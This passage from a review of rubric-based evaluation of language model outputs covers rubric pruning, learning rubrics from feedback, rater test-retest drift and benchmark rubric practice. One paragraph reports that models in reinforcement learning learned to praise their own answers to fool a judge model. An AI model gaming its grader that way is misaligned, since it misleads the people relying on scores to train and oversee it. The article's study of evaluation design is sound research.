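| Fibre content | 80% | 100% | −0.20 | +0.20 |
| Lower-sugar alternative | 100% | 80% | +0.20 | −0.20 |
| Verdict first | 40% | 100% | −0.60 | +0.60 |

If the evaluator assumes A is the strong model, the −0.10 threshold keeps only the criteria about sugar and alternatives, whereas assuming B is stronger keeps only those about fibre and the verdict. The two pruned rubrics share no criteria, and each gives a perfect score to the system the evaluator assumed was better. Human evaluators risk the same circularity when they pick a favourite early and then drop criteria on which it does badly.

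Tkachenko and colleagues tried and abandoned a step in which a model compared a response with an expert's answer and turned the differences into criteria. They found that the new criteria overfitted. The criteria tended to require the expert's particular choices, which would penalise other correct answers. Reading a good output can therefore make a rubric too narrow, even when an expert wrote that output.

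### Learning a rubric from a reviewer's comments

Reviewers often reveal their criteria in comments on particular passages, without writing a rubric. Yoshida, Kuroki and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback-to-Rubrics*, tested whether a model could infer a rubric from such comments. The model reads a set of comments and drafts a rubric that might explain them. It then uses the rubric to predict what the reviewer wrote about each passage, and a judge model scores the predictions from 0 to 10. The first model receives its prediction errors and the criteria it relied on, then revises the rubric. After ten rounds, the researchers keep the version that best predicts comments on a separate set of documents.

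For six domains, Yoshida and colleagues could compare the rubric with an existing expert reference. A judge model scored recall (how much of the reference the rubric covered) and precision (how well the rubric avoided excessive or inappropriate criteria). The scores are averages over five runs.

| Domain | Recall, first rubric | Recall, refined | Precision, first rubric | Precision, refined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
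| Biology | 9.60 | 10.00 | 10.00 | 10.00 |
| Chemistry | 8.96 | 9.80 | 5.28 | 6.32 |
| Cybersecurity | 9.88 | 9.96 | 8.56 | 7.50 |
| Education | 10.00 | 10.00 | 8.96 | 8.24 |
| Health | 3.00 | 6.80 | 7.40 | 7.24 |
| Materials | 7.00 | 8.86 | 7.72 | 7.52 |
| Average | 8.07 | 9.24 | 7.99 | 7.80 |

Recall rose in five of the six domains, and couldn't rise in education because it was already perfect. Precision fell in four domains, and average precision fell slightly. Health accounts for more than half of the total gain in recall, and without it the average gain drops from 1.17 points to about 0.64. The health scores also varied a lot between runs.

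These results are limited evidence about experts because a language model wrote the comments in all six domains, using the reference rubric as its guide. The experiment shows that a procedure can recover a written rubric from comments based on it, which is easier than recovering criteria that an expert has never put into words. The first rubric also came from the comments, so the table compares earlier and later rubrics but includes none from before the model saw any feedback.

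Two other sets of comments were written by people. On students' research proposals, the average score for predicting a reviewer's comments was 3.00 with no rubric, 3.21 with the first rubric and 3.42 with the refined one. On essays, the scores were 7.98, 8.54 and 8.71. The gains are small, and for the proposals they are no larger than the variation between runs.

The proposal rubric is still informative, because all the comments came from one reviewer. The first version had five criteria, covering missing citations, unscientific tone, overly broad research questions, unexplained theories and vague methods. The refined version broadened all five and added four more, covering misplaced content, unclear wording, literature reviews that only list papers, and things the student had done well.

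Both versions came from the same comments, so only the description of the reviewer's standards had changed. If a person had written the two versions, an observer might have concluded that the person's standards had expanded. The longer rubrics that dietitians and teachers wrote after reading answers could also be fuller descriptions of unchanged standards. Researchers could use this method to look for real drift by learning one rubric from a reviewer's early comments and another from the later ones, provided the documents in both sets were similar.

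### Extending human rubrics during training

Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, came closer to comparing criteria set before seeing responses with criteria set afterwards. They started with rubrics that people had written for individual prompts, averaging about 10 criteria for general questions and 18 for expert questions in science and mathematics. They used these rubrics to train a small model, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, by reinforcement learning, in which a model produces responses and learns to favour those that score higher.

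A fixed rubric has a particular weakness in training, where the model in effect aims for the criteria, as Sadler's students could once the criteria were published. Rezaei and colleagues cite earlier work in which models learned to praise their own answers, for instance by announcing that the advice below was the most relevant, which often fooled the judge. People who write a rubric beforehand rarely think to forbid such tricks, because the responses they have in mind don't contain them.

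In their method, a second model compares pairs of responses at each training step, one from the model being trained and the other from either the original model or the previous step's version. The second model lists differences that the rubric doesn't cover and turns them into weighted criteria. It is instructed to draw every new criterion from one of the two responses, not from its own knowledge. Eight comparisons per prompt yield about eight new criteria after duplicates are removed, and all the human criteria are kept.

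Rezaei and colleagues also give a mathematical reason for adding criteria. If the human criteria and their weights are correct but incomplete, then

error in a training step ≤ S × total weight of the missing criteria

where S measures how sensitive the model's responses are to small changes in its parameters. Adding a missing criterion with the right weight lowers this limit. The result assumes that each addition belongs to the true standard, however, and offers no protection against criteria that overfit to the responses on the screen.

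The researchers measured how well the trained model performed, not how well the extended rubrics matched a reference. They tested the model mainly on new prompts with human-written rubrics that contained none of the additions. The last column shows results on AlpacaEval, a public test in which a model judge compares answers with those of a reference model.

| Criteria used in training | Score, general prompts | Score, expert prompts | AlpacaEval win rate |
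|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 55.4 | 33.6 | 30.0% |
| Human rubric only | 61.0 | 39.2 | 46.4% |
| Plus the same general requirements for every prompt | 59.4 | 39.7 | 44.4% |
| Plus criteria from single responses | 62.9 | 40.9 | 48.1% |
| Plus criteria from pairs (original model) | 62.7 | 41.4 | 54.0% |
| Plus criteria from pairs (previous step) | 63.2 | 41.5 | 55.0% |

Training on the extended rubrics raised scores by about two points on criteria that people had written in advance, so in this case the late criteria seem to have reinforced the original standard. A longer list wasn't enough by itself, since adding the same general requirements to every rubric did not reliably help. But the study did not test having a model write the same number of extra criteria from each prompt alone, and Rubricon's pooled drafts suggest that this could have produced some of the gain.

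Comparing pairs of responses gave only slightly better scores than reading single responses on the human-written rubrics, but its advantage was larger on all four public tests, which cover general preference, science and mathematics. This resembles Hoeffler and Ariely's finding that students developed stable preferences fastest when they had to make real trade-offs. The experiment with pairs is a poor test of that parallel, though, because the conditions differed in more than the number of responses. The single responses came from the original model, while every pair included one from the model in training.

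Much of the improvement on AlpacaEval also came from longer answers. The best-scoring version raised the win rate by 8.6 points, but by only 2.4 after an adjustment for length. Criteria set after viewing outputs can reward longer answers, even though some criteria in this study explicitly discouraged excessive detail.

Gains on one test may not carry over to others. Criteria from single responses raised the model's score on the expert prompts by 1.7 points but lowered its accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, from 36.2% to 33.6%. That drop is about five of the test's 198 questions and could be due to chance. However, *When Rubrics Backfire* (ICLR, 2026) reports that rubric edits that pass standard validation can still make a model judge less accurate in another domain, so teams should check a revised rubric on every kind of prompt they plan to score.

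## Repeated ratings under criteria that stay the same

Freezing a rubric prevents later additions and rewordings, but an evaluator may still give the same output a different score a month later. Researchers can check for this by asking the same person to rate the same output again under the same criteria.

### Rating the same idea twice

In 2025, researchers at Duke University surveyed 63 scientists twice, a median of 23 days apart. The scientists came from six departments, ranging from biomedical engineering to sociology. Each survey contained seven research ideas. Six were generated by GPT-4o and differed between the two surveys, while the seventh, a control item, appeared in both. The control item summarised a real paper by someone else that was close to the scientist's field. All seven ideas had the same format so that the control item wouldn't stand out.

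The scientists rated each idea on eight dimensions, such as originality and clarity, and also gave it an overall quality score from 0 to 10. The instructions defined each dimension and described every level of its scale, with examples. All 63 people rated seven ideas in each of two surveys, which produced 7,938 ratings. Only the 1,134 ratings of control items show how consistent people were, because the other ideas changed between surveys.

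The control items were human ideas rather than model outputs, so the results apply to language model evaluation only by analogy. But judging a research idea is similar to judging an open-ended answer, since neither has an answer key.

### How repeatable the ratings were

The usual measure of test-retest reliability for numerical ratings is the intraclass correlation (ICC). In simplified form,

ICC = stable variance ÷ (stable variance + variance between repeat ratings)

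The ICC is 1 if everyone repeats their first rating exactly, and close to 0 if a person's second rating is no nearer to their own first rating than to anyone else's. The Duke researchers used the version for absolute agreement, which also counts a general rise or fall in ratings as inconsistency.

The ICC for overall quality was 0.586, so about 59% of the variance came from lasting differences between the scientists and between their control items, and the rest came from changes between the surveys. *A Comparative Evaluation of Three Large Language Models for Parent‐Centered Questions* gives the standard bands, in which an ICC from 0.50 to 0.75 is moderate.

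The standard error of measurement expresses the same result in points. It is the typical distance between one rating and the average that a person would give over many repeats, and here it was 1.585. The difference between two ratings contains the error of both, so its standard deviation is √2 × 1.585, or 2.24 points. The minimal detectable change, which is the smallest change in one person's rating that stands out from ordinary variation at the 95% level, is

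1.96 × √2 × 1.585 ≈ 4.4 points

A scientist who rates an idea 4 out of 10 one month and 8 the next may not have changed their mind about it.

Removing the participant whose rating changed most raises the ICC from 0.59 to 0.67 and lowers the average change from 0.44 to 0.31 points. The lower average implies that this person's rating rose by about 9 points on a scale of 0 to 10, which looks more like a slip or a misreading than a gradual change in standards.

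Averaging several ratings makes the result more reliable. *Beyond accuracy*, an evaluation of chatbot answers about postpartum health, calculates reliability separately for a single expert and for the average of three. The same reasoning applies to one person who rates an item three times. If the errors are independent, an ICC of 0.586 for one rating becomes 0.81 for the average of three.

The separate dimensions varied more. The table shows weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement between the two ratings and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The last column gives an estimate of how much each dimension counted towards the overall score.

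| Dimension | Agreement between the two ratings | 95% interval | Estimated weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptability (social, legal or political) | 0.63 | 0.39 to 0.78 | 0.11 |
| Originality | 0.60 | 0.40 to 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Departure from established approaches | 0.56 | 0.41 to 0.69 | −0.03 |
| Effectiveness | 0.54 | 0.33 to 0.71 | 0.58 |
| Ease of implementation | 0.52 | 0.24 to 0.74 | 0.20 |
| Relevance to the stated problem | 0.42 | 0.17 to 0.65 | 0.42 |
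| Clear link between action and result | 0.29 | 0.01 to 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Clarity | 0.29 | 0.02 to 0.54 | 0.54 |

Clarity had the second-largest weight and the lowest agreement, although the text hadn't changed and the instructions described each level of clarity. The low agreement may be partly statistical, because clarity had only three levels and kappa can be low when most ratings are the same. Suppose 55 of 63 people give the top score twice, four drop from the top score to the middle one, and four do the opposite. Then 87% repeat their rating, but kappa is slightly below zero.

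### Did the scientists' standards change?

The control items' overall scores rose by an average of 0.44 points. Individual changes had a standard deviation of 2.24, so the standard error of this average is 2.24 ÷ √63, or 0.28, and the 95% interval is about −0.12 to 1.0. The data are therefore compatible with both no average change and a rise of a full point.

The Duke researchers nevertheless concluded that ratings had drifted upwards and that the scientists had become slightly more lenient. Their main analysis left out six people whose ratings had changed most. These six had lowered their ratings by about 1.2 points on average, so leaving them out increased the average rise to 0.61 points. Surveys commonly exclude extreme responses, but this study was measuring how much people's ratings change, and the exclusion removed those who changed most. The exclusion rule is also unclear, since the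 same stated threshold removes six people in one part of the paper and one in another. Under the alternative rules the researchers tried, the average rise ranged from 0.31 to 0.48 points, and it was statistically significant under only one of them.

Greater leniency should also have raised the ratings on most of the eight dimensions, but none changed significantly. However, the dimension scales had only three or four levels, so a small shift could easily have gone undetected.

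The researchers also concluded that the scientists' priorities had stayed the same, because the weights of the eight dimensions did not change significantly. But the study could have detected only large changes. The standard errors of the main weights average about 0.08. If each survey contributed half of the information, the difference between one dimension's weights in the two surveys would have a standard error of about 0.17. A change would then have to be about 0.33 to reach significance, even before correcting for testing eight dimensions, and the largest weight was only 0.58. The weights are also group averages, so the weight of originality could have stayed the same even if half of the scientists had come to care more about it and half less.

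### Correcting for drift with a control item

The AI-generated ideas in the second survey were supposed to be better than those in the first. After the first survey, the researchers had adjusted a model judge to match the scientists' ratings and used it to select new ideas. The new ideas scored 0.29 points higher than the old ones, which looks like an improvement. But the control items hadn't improved at all, and their scores had risen as well. The researchers therefore subtracted one change from the other:

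corrected gain = change in AI ideas − change in control item

| | All 63 scientists | Without the six excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Change in AI ideas | +0.29 | +0.28 |
| Change in control items | +0.44 | +0.61 |
| Corrected gain | −0.16 | −0.33 |
| 95% interval | −0.77 to 0.45 | −0.86 to 0.19 |

(The first difference is −0.16 instead of −0.15 because of rounding.)

The Duke researchers' claim that the apparent gain disappeared once they accounted for drift is too strong for the full sample, because the interval includes a gain of 0.45 points, larger than the uncorrected gain. The results do show that a team without a control item could have reported progress that it had no good evidence for.

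Most of the uncertainty in the corrected gain probably comes from the control item. The corrected gain has a standard error of about 0.31, and the control item's average change has a standard error of 0.28. Each scientist rated six AI-generated ideas per survey but only one control item. If rating errors were independent between items, four control items per person would halve the control's standard error to 0.14. The researchers used only one because they worried about response rates.

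The correction also assumes that whatever raised the control scores would have raised the AI scores by the same amount. But the scientists had seen the control item before, while the new AI ideas were unfamiliar. If familiarity made the control item easier to understand or more appealing, subtracting the rise in its scores would hide a real improvement in the AI ideas. The researchers acknowledge they can't rule out familiarity effects. A team could test for them by having a second group of raters score the same items for the first time during the second survey.

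Another result about the model judge is ambiguous in the same way. Adjusting the judge raised its correlation with human scores on the first survey's ideas from 0.19 to 0.32, but the correlation was weaker in the second survey. Changing human standards or overfitting to the first set of ratings could explain this. Selection could too, because the judge had picked the new ideas for their high scores, and a correlation tends to shrink when the items all score similarly.

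### Noise or drift?

A low ICC can come from noise or drift. Ratings are noisy when a person applies a stable standard imperfectly, so they scatter around the same value. Drift is a change in the standard itself, after which ratings scatter around a new value. Averaging more ratings reduces noise, but if the standard has drifted, averaging ratings from different months mixes different standards.

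Two ratings per person can't separate noise from lasting drift. A change from 4 to 8 could be either, and an average change of zero could come from people drifting in opposite directions. A third rating would help, because noise makes the first and third ratings differ by about as much as the first and second, whereas lasting drift usually makes the gap grow. Repeating an item within one session would also help estimate noise alone, although people might remember their first answer.

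In the Duke study, the time between surveys did not significantly predict whether the control item's score went up or down (p = 0.51). This doesn't rule out larger changes in both directions after longer gaps. Control items tended to score lower when better ideas came before them, as Sadler's argument about essays would predict, but this effect wasn't significant either (p = 0.16).

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) found similar inconsistency in judgments of chatbot answers after a much shorter gap. People compared two answers to one of their own past ChatGPT queries. Only one of the answers used stored information about them. Ten participants judged the same pairs again three days later, without seeing their earlier choices.

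| First judgment | Preferred the same answer again | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One answer "slightly better" | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| One answer "much better" | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

Noise alone could produce these results. Suppose each person has a fixed preference between two answers and reports it correctly 80% of the time. The two reports will match if both are right (0.8 × 0.8) or both are wrong (0.2 × 0.2), for a total of exactly 68%. Noise should also reverse slight preferences most easily, and these were less consistent, though with so few people the difference could be due to chance. But the participants had no rubric, so some may have considered accuracy on the first day and tone on the second. The researchers responded by testing their models only on strong preferences. That gives cleaner data but excludes close comparisons, which are common when developers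 compare good systems.

Some repeat ratings change because people notice more the second time. In *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025), raters reviewed marked-up machine translations using a fixed scheme for classifying errors. They changed their own earlier marks less than those made by other people or automatic systems, and a main benefit of the second pass was finding errors they had missed. A score can therefore fall on the second pass because the rater reads more carefully, even if the standard stays the same. The raters could see the earlier marks, which probably made them more consistent than people who start from scratch.

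The pattern of changes can also help distinguish random error from a change in how an evaluator understands the criteria. Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, had one expert divide three Sumerian myths into segments and label each with one of seven functions, then repeat the task months later. The expert divided the texts in much the same places but labelled the segments differently. The sequence of labels was similar each time but shifted by one step. Random errors would be unlikely to produce such a regular shift, so it looks more like a change in how the expert understood the labels. The study involved only one person reading ancient literature, but the method would work for model outputs too. Researchers could check whether an evaluator's changed verdicts cluster on particular criteria or kinds of answer.

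One person can be much more consistent on some questions than on others. In *AttuneBench* (2026), a test of emotional intelligence in chatbots, an annotator happened to receive their own earlier conversation and tried to reproduce their ratings from weeks before. They matched all of their clarity ratings and none of their fit ratings. A single conversation isn't enough to show which kinds of criteria are usually stable, and clarity was one of the least repeatable dimensions in the Duke study.

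### When evaluators merge the criteria

In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) used evaluators' written explanations to find out how they had understood each criterion. Three evaluators judged 92 answers from ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Le Chat in three rounds of 10, 7 and 6 prompts. Two analysts rated the answers themselves before reading the evaluators' comments, to limit hindsight bias, and then looked for explanations that didn't fit their criterion.

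In the first round, the form gave each criterion a name, a question and a five-point scale. The analysts found that evaluators confused 11 of the criteria with others. Comments under "depth", for example, were sometimes about bias, correctness or how natural the answer sounded. In the second round, the form kept the questions but removed the names, and the analysts listed six criteria that evaluators confused. The third-round form had only a question about whether the answer had any errors or gaps, and space to describe them.

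Some evaluators added requirements that were in neither the prompt nor the criteria. When a prompt asked what public health problem had stained the 2024 Olympics, one evaluator complained that the answer gave only one of several problems. Another prompt came from a user who could visit Japan only in mid-May and wanted to see cherry blossom. All three evaluators rated Le Chat's answer as relevant, although it suggested festivals held at other times and mentioned only at the end that most of the blossom would be over.

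Evaluators also applied the same criterion differently. One gave a travel answer the lowest score for relevance because it had no actual train schedule. The second noted that it had no timetable or costs and gave it a middling score. The third gave it the highest score without comment.

Agreement could be just as misleading. In the third round, all three evaluators gave the same verdict on an answer about laws restricting AI in public schools, but one thought it was out of date, another that it was incomplete, and the third that it was off topic. A study that recorded only the verdicts would have counted this as perfect agreement.

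Oliveira and colleagues report that evaluators gradually came to accept speculative answers as good enough, but their study can't establish this because the prompts and the form changed between rounds and no answer appeared twice. The third round deliberately included questions about things that don't exist, such as a UNESCO charter on AI education, so evaluators may have missed more errors because the errors were harder to spot. The counts of confused criteria in the first two rounds aren't comparable either, because the analysts mainly examined middling scores and answers with comments in the first round but examined everything in the second.

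The wording of the criteria partly caused the confusion. The first-round question for "up-to-dateness" was whether the answer gave its information "without any indication of the lack of data". It didn't mention dates, so an evaluator could reasonably read it as a question about completeness. The question for "agreement" covered whether the information was justified and explained as well as free of contradictions, so it overlapped with "depth". The researchers reworded some of the questions for the second round, and the one for up-to-dateness then referred directly to whether the information was up to date.

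*Plausibility as Failure* is therefore better evidence that evaluators can merge or reinterpret written criteria than that they do so more over time. The study is also small, and its evaluators belonged to the research team. They often showed no sign of noticing that they were using one criterion to judge another, whereas participants in the EvalGen study who relaxed the proper-noun rule knew they were changing it.

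### What a frozen rubric leaves free

Freezing a rubric keeps its written criteria the same, and the weights too if a formula calculates the total. The Duke scientists gave overall scores directly, so they could change how much each dimension counted even though the dimensions stayed the same. With both a frozen rubric and a formula, raters can still change how they interpret the criteria and how leniently they score.

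Regular discussion may help raters keep interpreting criteria in the same way. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, six clinicians used one rubric to rate three sets of 30 chatbot conversations, with check-ins between sets. Agreement between them was 0.81 after the first set, 0.78 after two and 0.77 after all three, a decline well within the margin of error. It is unknown whether agreement would have fallen further without the check-ins. Measuring agreement also can't reveal a change in interpretation that all the raters share, and check-ins could even cause one. In 63 of the clinicians' 229 disagreements, one rated the chatbot's behaviour as best practice and another rated it as potentially very harmful.

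Replacing people with a model judge removes much of the variation between repeats. In *Test-Retest Reliability of Large Language Models and Their Concordance With Human Experts*, models scored clinical summaries five times with a fixed rubric and had intraclass correlation coefficients of at least 0.88. But a judge that misreads a criterion can misread it the same way every time, so these figures don't show that the scores were right.

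Human inconsistency matters less when evaluators rate two systems in the same session, with the answers shuffled. A general change in leniency then affects both systems, and random errors tend to cancel out over many answers. Teams that compare this month's scores with last month's, however, need more than one control item per person. With the variation in the Duke study, a team using one control item each would need about 160 people for an 80% chance of detecting an average shift of half a point. With four control items each and independent errors, it would need about 40.

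To reveal a subtle change in standards, a control item has to be a borderline case on the criterion that might change. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate how similar pairs of answers were, and included some identical pairs, which received the top score 46 times out of 48. Identical pairs catch people who aren't paying attention, but they are too easy to reveal a subtle change. Similarly, if an evaluator of the cereal answers begins to penalise late verdicts, a control answer that opens with its verdict will get the same score as before and so won't reveal the change.

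## How development teams and benchmark builders set criteria in practice

In most of the studies so far, researchers chose the tasks to observe how people evaluate. Development teams need criteria for a product they are building, and benchmark builders need them to compare many models on a standard test. Both must decide whether anyone may change the criteria after reading outputs.

### Experts editing a draft

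In mid-2025, Annalisa Szymanski, who led the interviews with dietitians and teachers, spent 12 weeks on a US university team that was building a chatbot to advise lecturers on teaching. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* draws on interviews, the team's documents and 70.8 hours of observation.

The three developers drafted the first criteria from online guides to good practice, but decided they were too generic. Their project manager guessed that criteria written without experts would rate six out of ten and that expert input could raise this to about nine. The developers then held three 90-minute workshops, each with two paid teaching experts. The experts first heard how a model judge would apply the criteria, then read and edited the draft. After that, they compared some of the chatbot's answers with the judge's scores and then used the chatbot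 themselves.

While reading the draft, the experts made the criteria more descriptive. After seeing answers and scores, they disagreed with some of the judge's ratings and tried to fix this with minor edits that clarified the wording, adjusted the scales and added context. Using the chatbot revealed some usability problems but led to no major changes in the criteria.

This is weak evidence that experts' criteria are stable, because the experts couldn't rerun the judge. They couldn't check whether rewording a criterion had fixed the disagreement, so they had little reason to try a second or bolder edit. EvalAssist users could rerun the judge whenever they liked, and many kept editing. One of the teaching experts asked to be able to change a few words during the session and see how an output's score changed.

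The workshops also left little time to reconsider the criteria. Several experts called them intense, and one would have liked to see the criteria beforehand to connect them with their own work. Another kept forgetting that the task was to evaluate the criteria, not the chatbot. Because the developers had drafted the criteria, an expert who left one unchanged may only have found it acceptable, which is little evidence of whether the experts would have kept criteria they had written themselves.

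The developers kept revising their criteria after the workshops. Their technical lead said that if most scores on a criterion were perfect, the criterion might not be important, and the team would try another to see whether it separated their chatbot from a standard GPT model. This is a reasonable way to look for differences, but it changes what the scores mean. Suppose a team scores two chatbots on 20 criteria. Both meet the same 12, and one meets five of the remaining eight while the other meets three. They score 85% and 75%. If the team drops the 12 criteria that both meet, the scores become about 63% and 38%. The same chatbot leads, but by 25 points instead of 10, and both look much worse.

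The people applying the criteria also changed. The team had asked the experts to grade the chatbot's answers, but this soon proved too tedious because it meant reading whole conversations, deciding which criteria applied and justifying each rating. The developers took over, reasoning that the workshops had taught them how an expert would grade. They also tried different instructions for the judge until its rankings came closer to the human ones. Both steps can change what an answer has to do to meet a criterion, even though neither alters the criterion's wording.

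### Building expert comments into an existing rubric

In *Pairing Expert Critique with LLM-Driven Refinement*, Microsoft researchers Ling, Admassu and Rosenthal (2026) describe a method in which professionals comment on model answers and a language model uses their comments to revise the rubric. They tried it on business briefs, which are short analyses of a company's performance and prospects. In two rounds, 411 finance and business professionals wrote 3,853 critiques of answers to 520 questions. For each question they saw three answers side by side, voted for the best, and said what they liked about it and what would improve it.

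The method assumes an existing baseline rubric that contains the product's requirements and the team's guesses about what makes a good answer. The model must keep each baseline criterion or strengthen it with wording from the comments. It may add a criterion only where the comments reveal a gap in the baseline.

Ling and colleagues don't report how many criteria the model kept, strengthened or added, so readers can't tell how much the rubric changed. The model could not drop a baseline criterion, even if every professional had thought it was pointless, so their feedback could only reinforce or extend the baseline. "Strengthened" can also cover large changes, since requiring a clickable link after every figure could produce a very different pass rate from requiring sources.

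The feedback yielded five main dimensions: depth, clarity and brevity, structure, summaries and comparison tables, and citations. Three of them are largely about presentation. Similarly, the dietitians began to ask for clear, well-formatted answers only after reading some. But the professionals never wrote criteria beforehand, so it is unclear whether they already cared about these things. Ling and colleagues also acknowledge that showing answers side by side may draw attention to their appearance and discourage close reading.

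Some of the criteria may not have come from the professionals. About a third of the suggestions for improvement were blank or no longer than five words, and the model whose analysis formed the basis of the rubric added expectations that people hadn't always expressed, such as comparing a company with its peers. A single rubric also hides disagreement. In the first round, only 25 of the 101 questions had an answer that won more than 60% of the votes.

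The researchers then had the model rewrite answers and asked 100 other professionals to rate the original and rewritten versions out of ten. The original answers averaged 6.87, those rewritten with the help of the comments averaged 7.33, and those rewritten using only the votes and the model's own knowledge averaged 7.29. These ratings tested the rewritten answers, not the rubric. The small difference between the two rewritten sets also gives no sign that the written comments, which were the basis for revising the rubric, contributed much beyond the votes. A direct test would score the same answers with the baseline and revised rubrics and check which scores better predict the professionals' ratings. The survey's 1,500 ratings could be used for this.

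### Hiding the answers from rubric writers

*RubricBench*, published in March 2026, used blind rubric writing, in which the people who write the criteria do not see the responses, "to prevent post-hoc bias". It also excluded any criterion that depended on a feature of a particular response.

Two annotators each wrote a rubric independently for every instruction, and a senior reviewer merged the two, keeping only the criteria that reflected a consensus. The finished rubrics have between two and ten yes-or-no criteria, usually four to six. Annotators could include requirements that the instruction only implies, such as rest breaks and accessible routes in a walking tour for elderly people. Merging by consensus removes one person's odd preferences, but it can also remove a good criterion that only one person thought of.

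Before finishing, the builders checked their rubrics against held-out model responses to make sure that the criteria separated good answers from bad ones. The benchmark doesn't compare these responses, so the check shouldn't favour either side of a comparison. In the paper, they don't say how many rubrics changed as a result.

One of the benchmark's examples shows that human annotators can foresee a fault without first seeing an answer that has it. A user asks what the savings will be on 120,000 over 30 years and gives no interest rate. The human rubric requires the answer to state that information is missing, avoid a figure based on guesses, and ask the user for the rate. The model-written rubric checks the arithmetic, so it rewards an answer that assumes a rate of 3% and penalises one that asks for the real rate.

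To find out how much the rubrics themselves mattered, the builders had two people choose the better answer in each of 100 pairs, using either the human-written rubrics or rubrics written by Google's Gemini. Gemini did the same task. The table shows how often each evaluator chose the answer that the benchmark labels as better.

| Evaluator | With human-written rubrics | With Gemini-written rubrics |
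|---|---|---|
| People | 92% | 61% |
| Gemini | 83% | 54% |

Random choices would be right half the time, so people using the generated rubrics did only a little better than guessing. But the test compares human-written rubrics with model-written ones, and in the benchmark's main set-up both are fixed in advance, since the models also write theirs from the instruction alone. The test doesn't include a rubric that someone revised after reading the answers, so it can't show whether revision would have raised or lowered the 92%.

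The result is some evidence that people can write useful criteria in advance. It would be stronger evidence if some people had judged the pairs without a rubric, because part of the 92% may come from the evaluators' own judgment. Choosing between two answers is also a lenient test, because a fault that both share can't affect the choice.

A model may still get most comparisons right when its rubric omits most of the criteria the rubric's writers wanted. When the builders gave Gemini 3 Flash two criteria picked at random from each human rubric, it chose correctly 75.4% of the time, compared with 85.3% when it had up to eight.

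Writing a rubric blind also doesn't stop a judge from adding criteria later. In one pair of answers about hydration, both met every criterion, and the rubric had no rule for ties. The judge model preferred one answer because it fitted better with "healthy hydration practices", which the rubric didn't mention. Sadler saw human assessors similarly let a quality missing from the list influence the grade.

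### A seven-step check on business questions

Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*, used blind rubric writing to check automatically generated criteria. Their benchmark, published in July 2026, has 615 questions based on business school case studies. Each case comes with a solution written for instructors, which an automated process turns into a checklist. A model judge then uses the checklist to grade answers. Three people trained in grading business cases wrote their own rubrics for a sample of questions, using a web interface that revealed material in stages.

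| Step | What appears | What the annotator does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Case, question and instructor's solution | Decides whether the question and solution are usable |
| 2 | Nothing new | Writes a rubric with at least three criteria |
| 3 | The model's answer | Marks which of their own criteria it meets |
| 4 | The automated rubric | Rates it as acceptable, mainly acceptable or unacceptable |
| 5 | The judge's score and reasoning | Rates the grading on the same scale |
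| 6 | Both rubrics side by side | Says whether they align, differ validly or differ invalidly |
| 7 | Both scores side by side | Prefers one score or calls them equivalent |

The annotator finishes the rubric before seeing the model's answer, and finishes grading before seeing the judge's score, so neither can influence the work done before it appears. In the EvalAssist study, a few people changed their own verdicts after reading a judge's explanation. In this workflow, an explanation could affect only the opinions in the last three steps.

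The annotators wrote their rubrics without seeing the model's answer, but they could read the instructor's solution throughout. The Rubricon researchers found that criteria derived from an expert's answer tended to require that expert's particular choices, and the same could happen here. Sharing a solution should also make the annotators' rubrics more alike than if they had all worked from the question alone.

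Even so, the annotators often disagreed. On the ten questions that all three completed, their rubrics averaged 10.7 criteria, and two annotators' rubrics for the same question differed in length by an average of 3.6 criteria. Only 14 of the 30 pairs of human scores (46.7%) were within 10 percentage points of each other. In a rubric of average length, one criterion counts for about 9 points, so more than half of the pairs differed by more than a single criterion would account for. The three scores for one answer ranged from 0% to 100%.

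The automated scores were within 10 points of the human scores 40% of the time. Their rank correlation with the human scores was 0.54, and they averaged 6.4 points higher. Patel and colleagues conclude that the automated scores match human scores almost as well as people's scores match each other. This is fair, but agreement between people is a low standard here, and ten questions are too few to measure the difference precisely.

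Each annotator graded with their own rubric, so the scores can't show whether people disagreed because they had written different criteria or because some were more lenient. Having each annotator also grade the answer with a colleague's rubric would help separate these causes.

The protocol also does not measure how annotators would revise their criteria. Each annotator wrote a rubric before seeing the model's answer, then read the answer and the automated rubric. Asking them what they would change in their own rubric would have provided a before-and-after comparison for little extra work. The best time to ask would have been right after step 3, when they had seen the answer but not the automated rubric. Because the first three steps resemble the start of the staged workflow that Szymanski and colleagues proposed, this question would also have tested part of that proposal.

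### Revising on trial outputs, then stopping

In *PPT-EVAL*, Gandhi, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026) revised their rubrics using trial outputs before testing any of the systems they wanted to compare. Their benchmark asks AI agents to edit PowerPoint presentations. Language models drafted a rubric for each of the 120 tasks, and six people corrected the drafts in two rounds. The reviewers imitated different levels of task completion to see whether each rubric gave sensible scores. This took about 150 hours, or 75 minutes per task.

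The team then ran a more formal trial on 30 of the tasks. Annotators made two to four versions of each presentation, from no progress to perfect completion, and the researchers compared the rubrics' scores with the intended levels. The rank correlation (Kendall's tau) was 0.77. The researchers fixed the problems the trial exposed in these 30 rubrics before testing the agents.

No competing agent had produced the trial versions, so nobody could tailor the repairs to one competitor's work. But people had made the trial versions to represent chosen levels of success, and an agent may fail in ways that nobody thought to imitate.

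The 0.77 describes the rubrics before the repairs, and Gandhi and colleagues say that it slightly underestimates the quality of the final benchmark. That is probably right for the 30 repaired rubrics, but the other 90 didn't go through this trial. If the 30 were typical, the other 90 still contain similar problems. Measuring how much the repairs helped would take new trial versions, because the researchers used the old ones to find the faults.

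The researchers also changed the way criteria combine into a score. Their rubrics build on those of an earlier benchmark, Mind2Web 2, which divides criteria into critical and non-critical ones. Under its rule, failing one critical criterion completely makes the score zero, and an attempt that meets them all gets the average of its non-critical scores. Gandhi and colleagues found that this often gave no credit for real progress, and replaced it with

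score = critical average − 0.3 × (1 − non-critical average)

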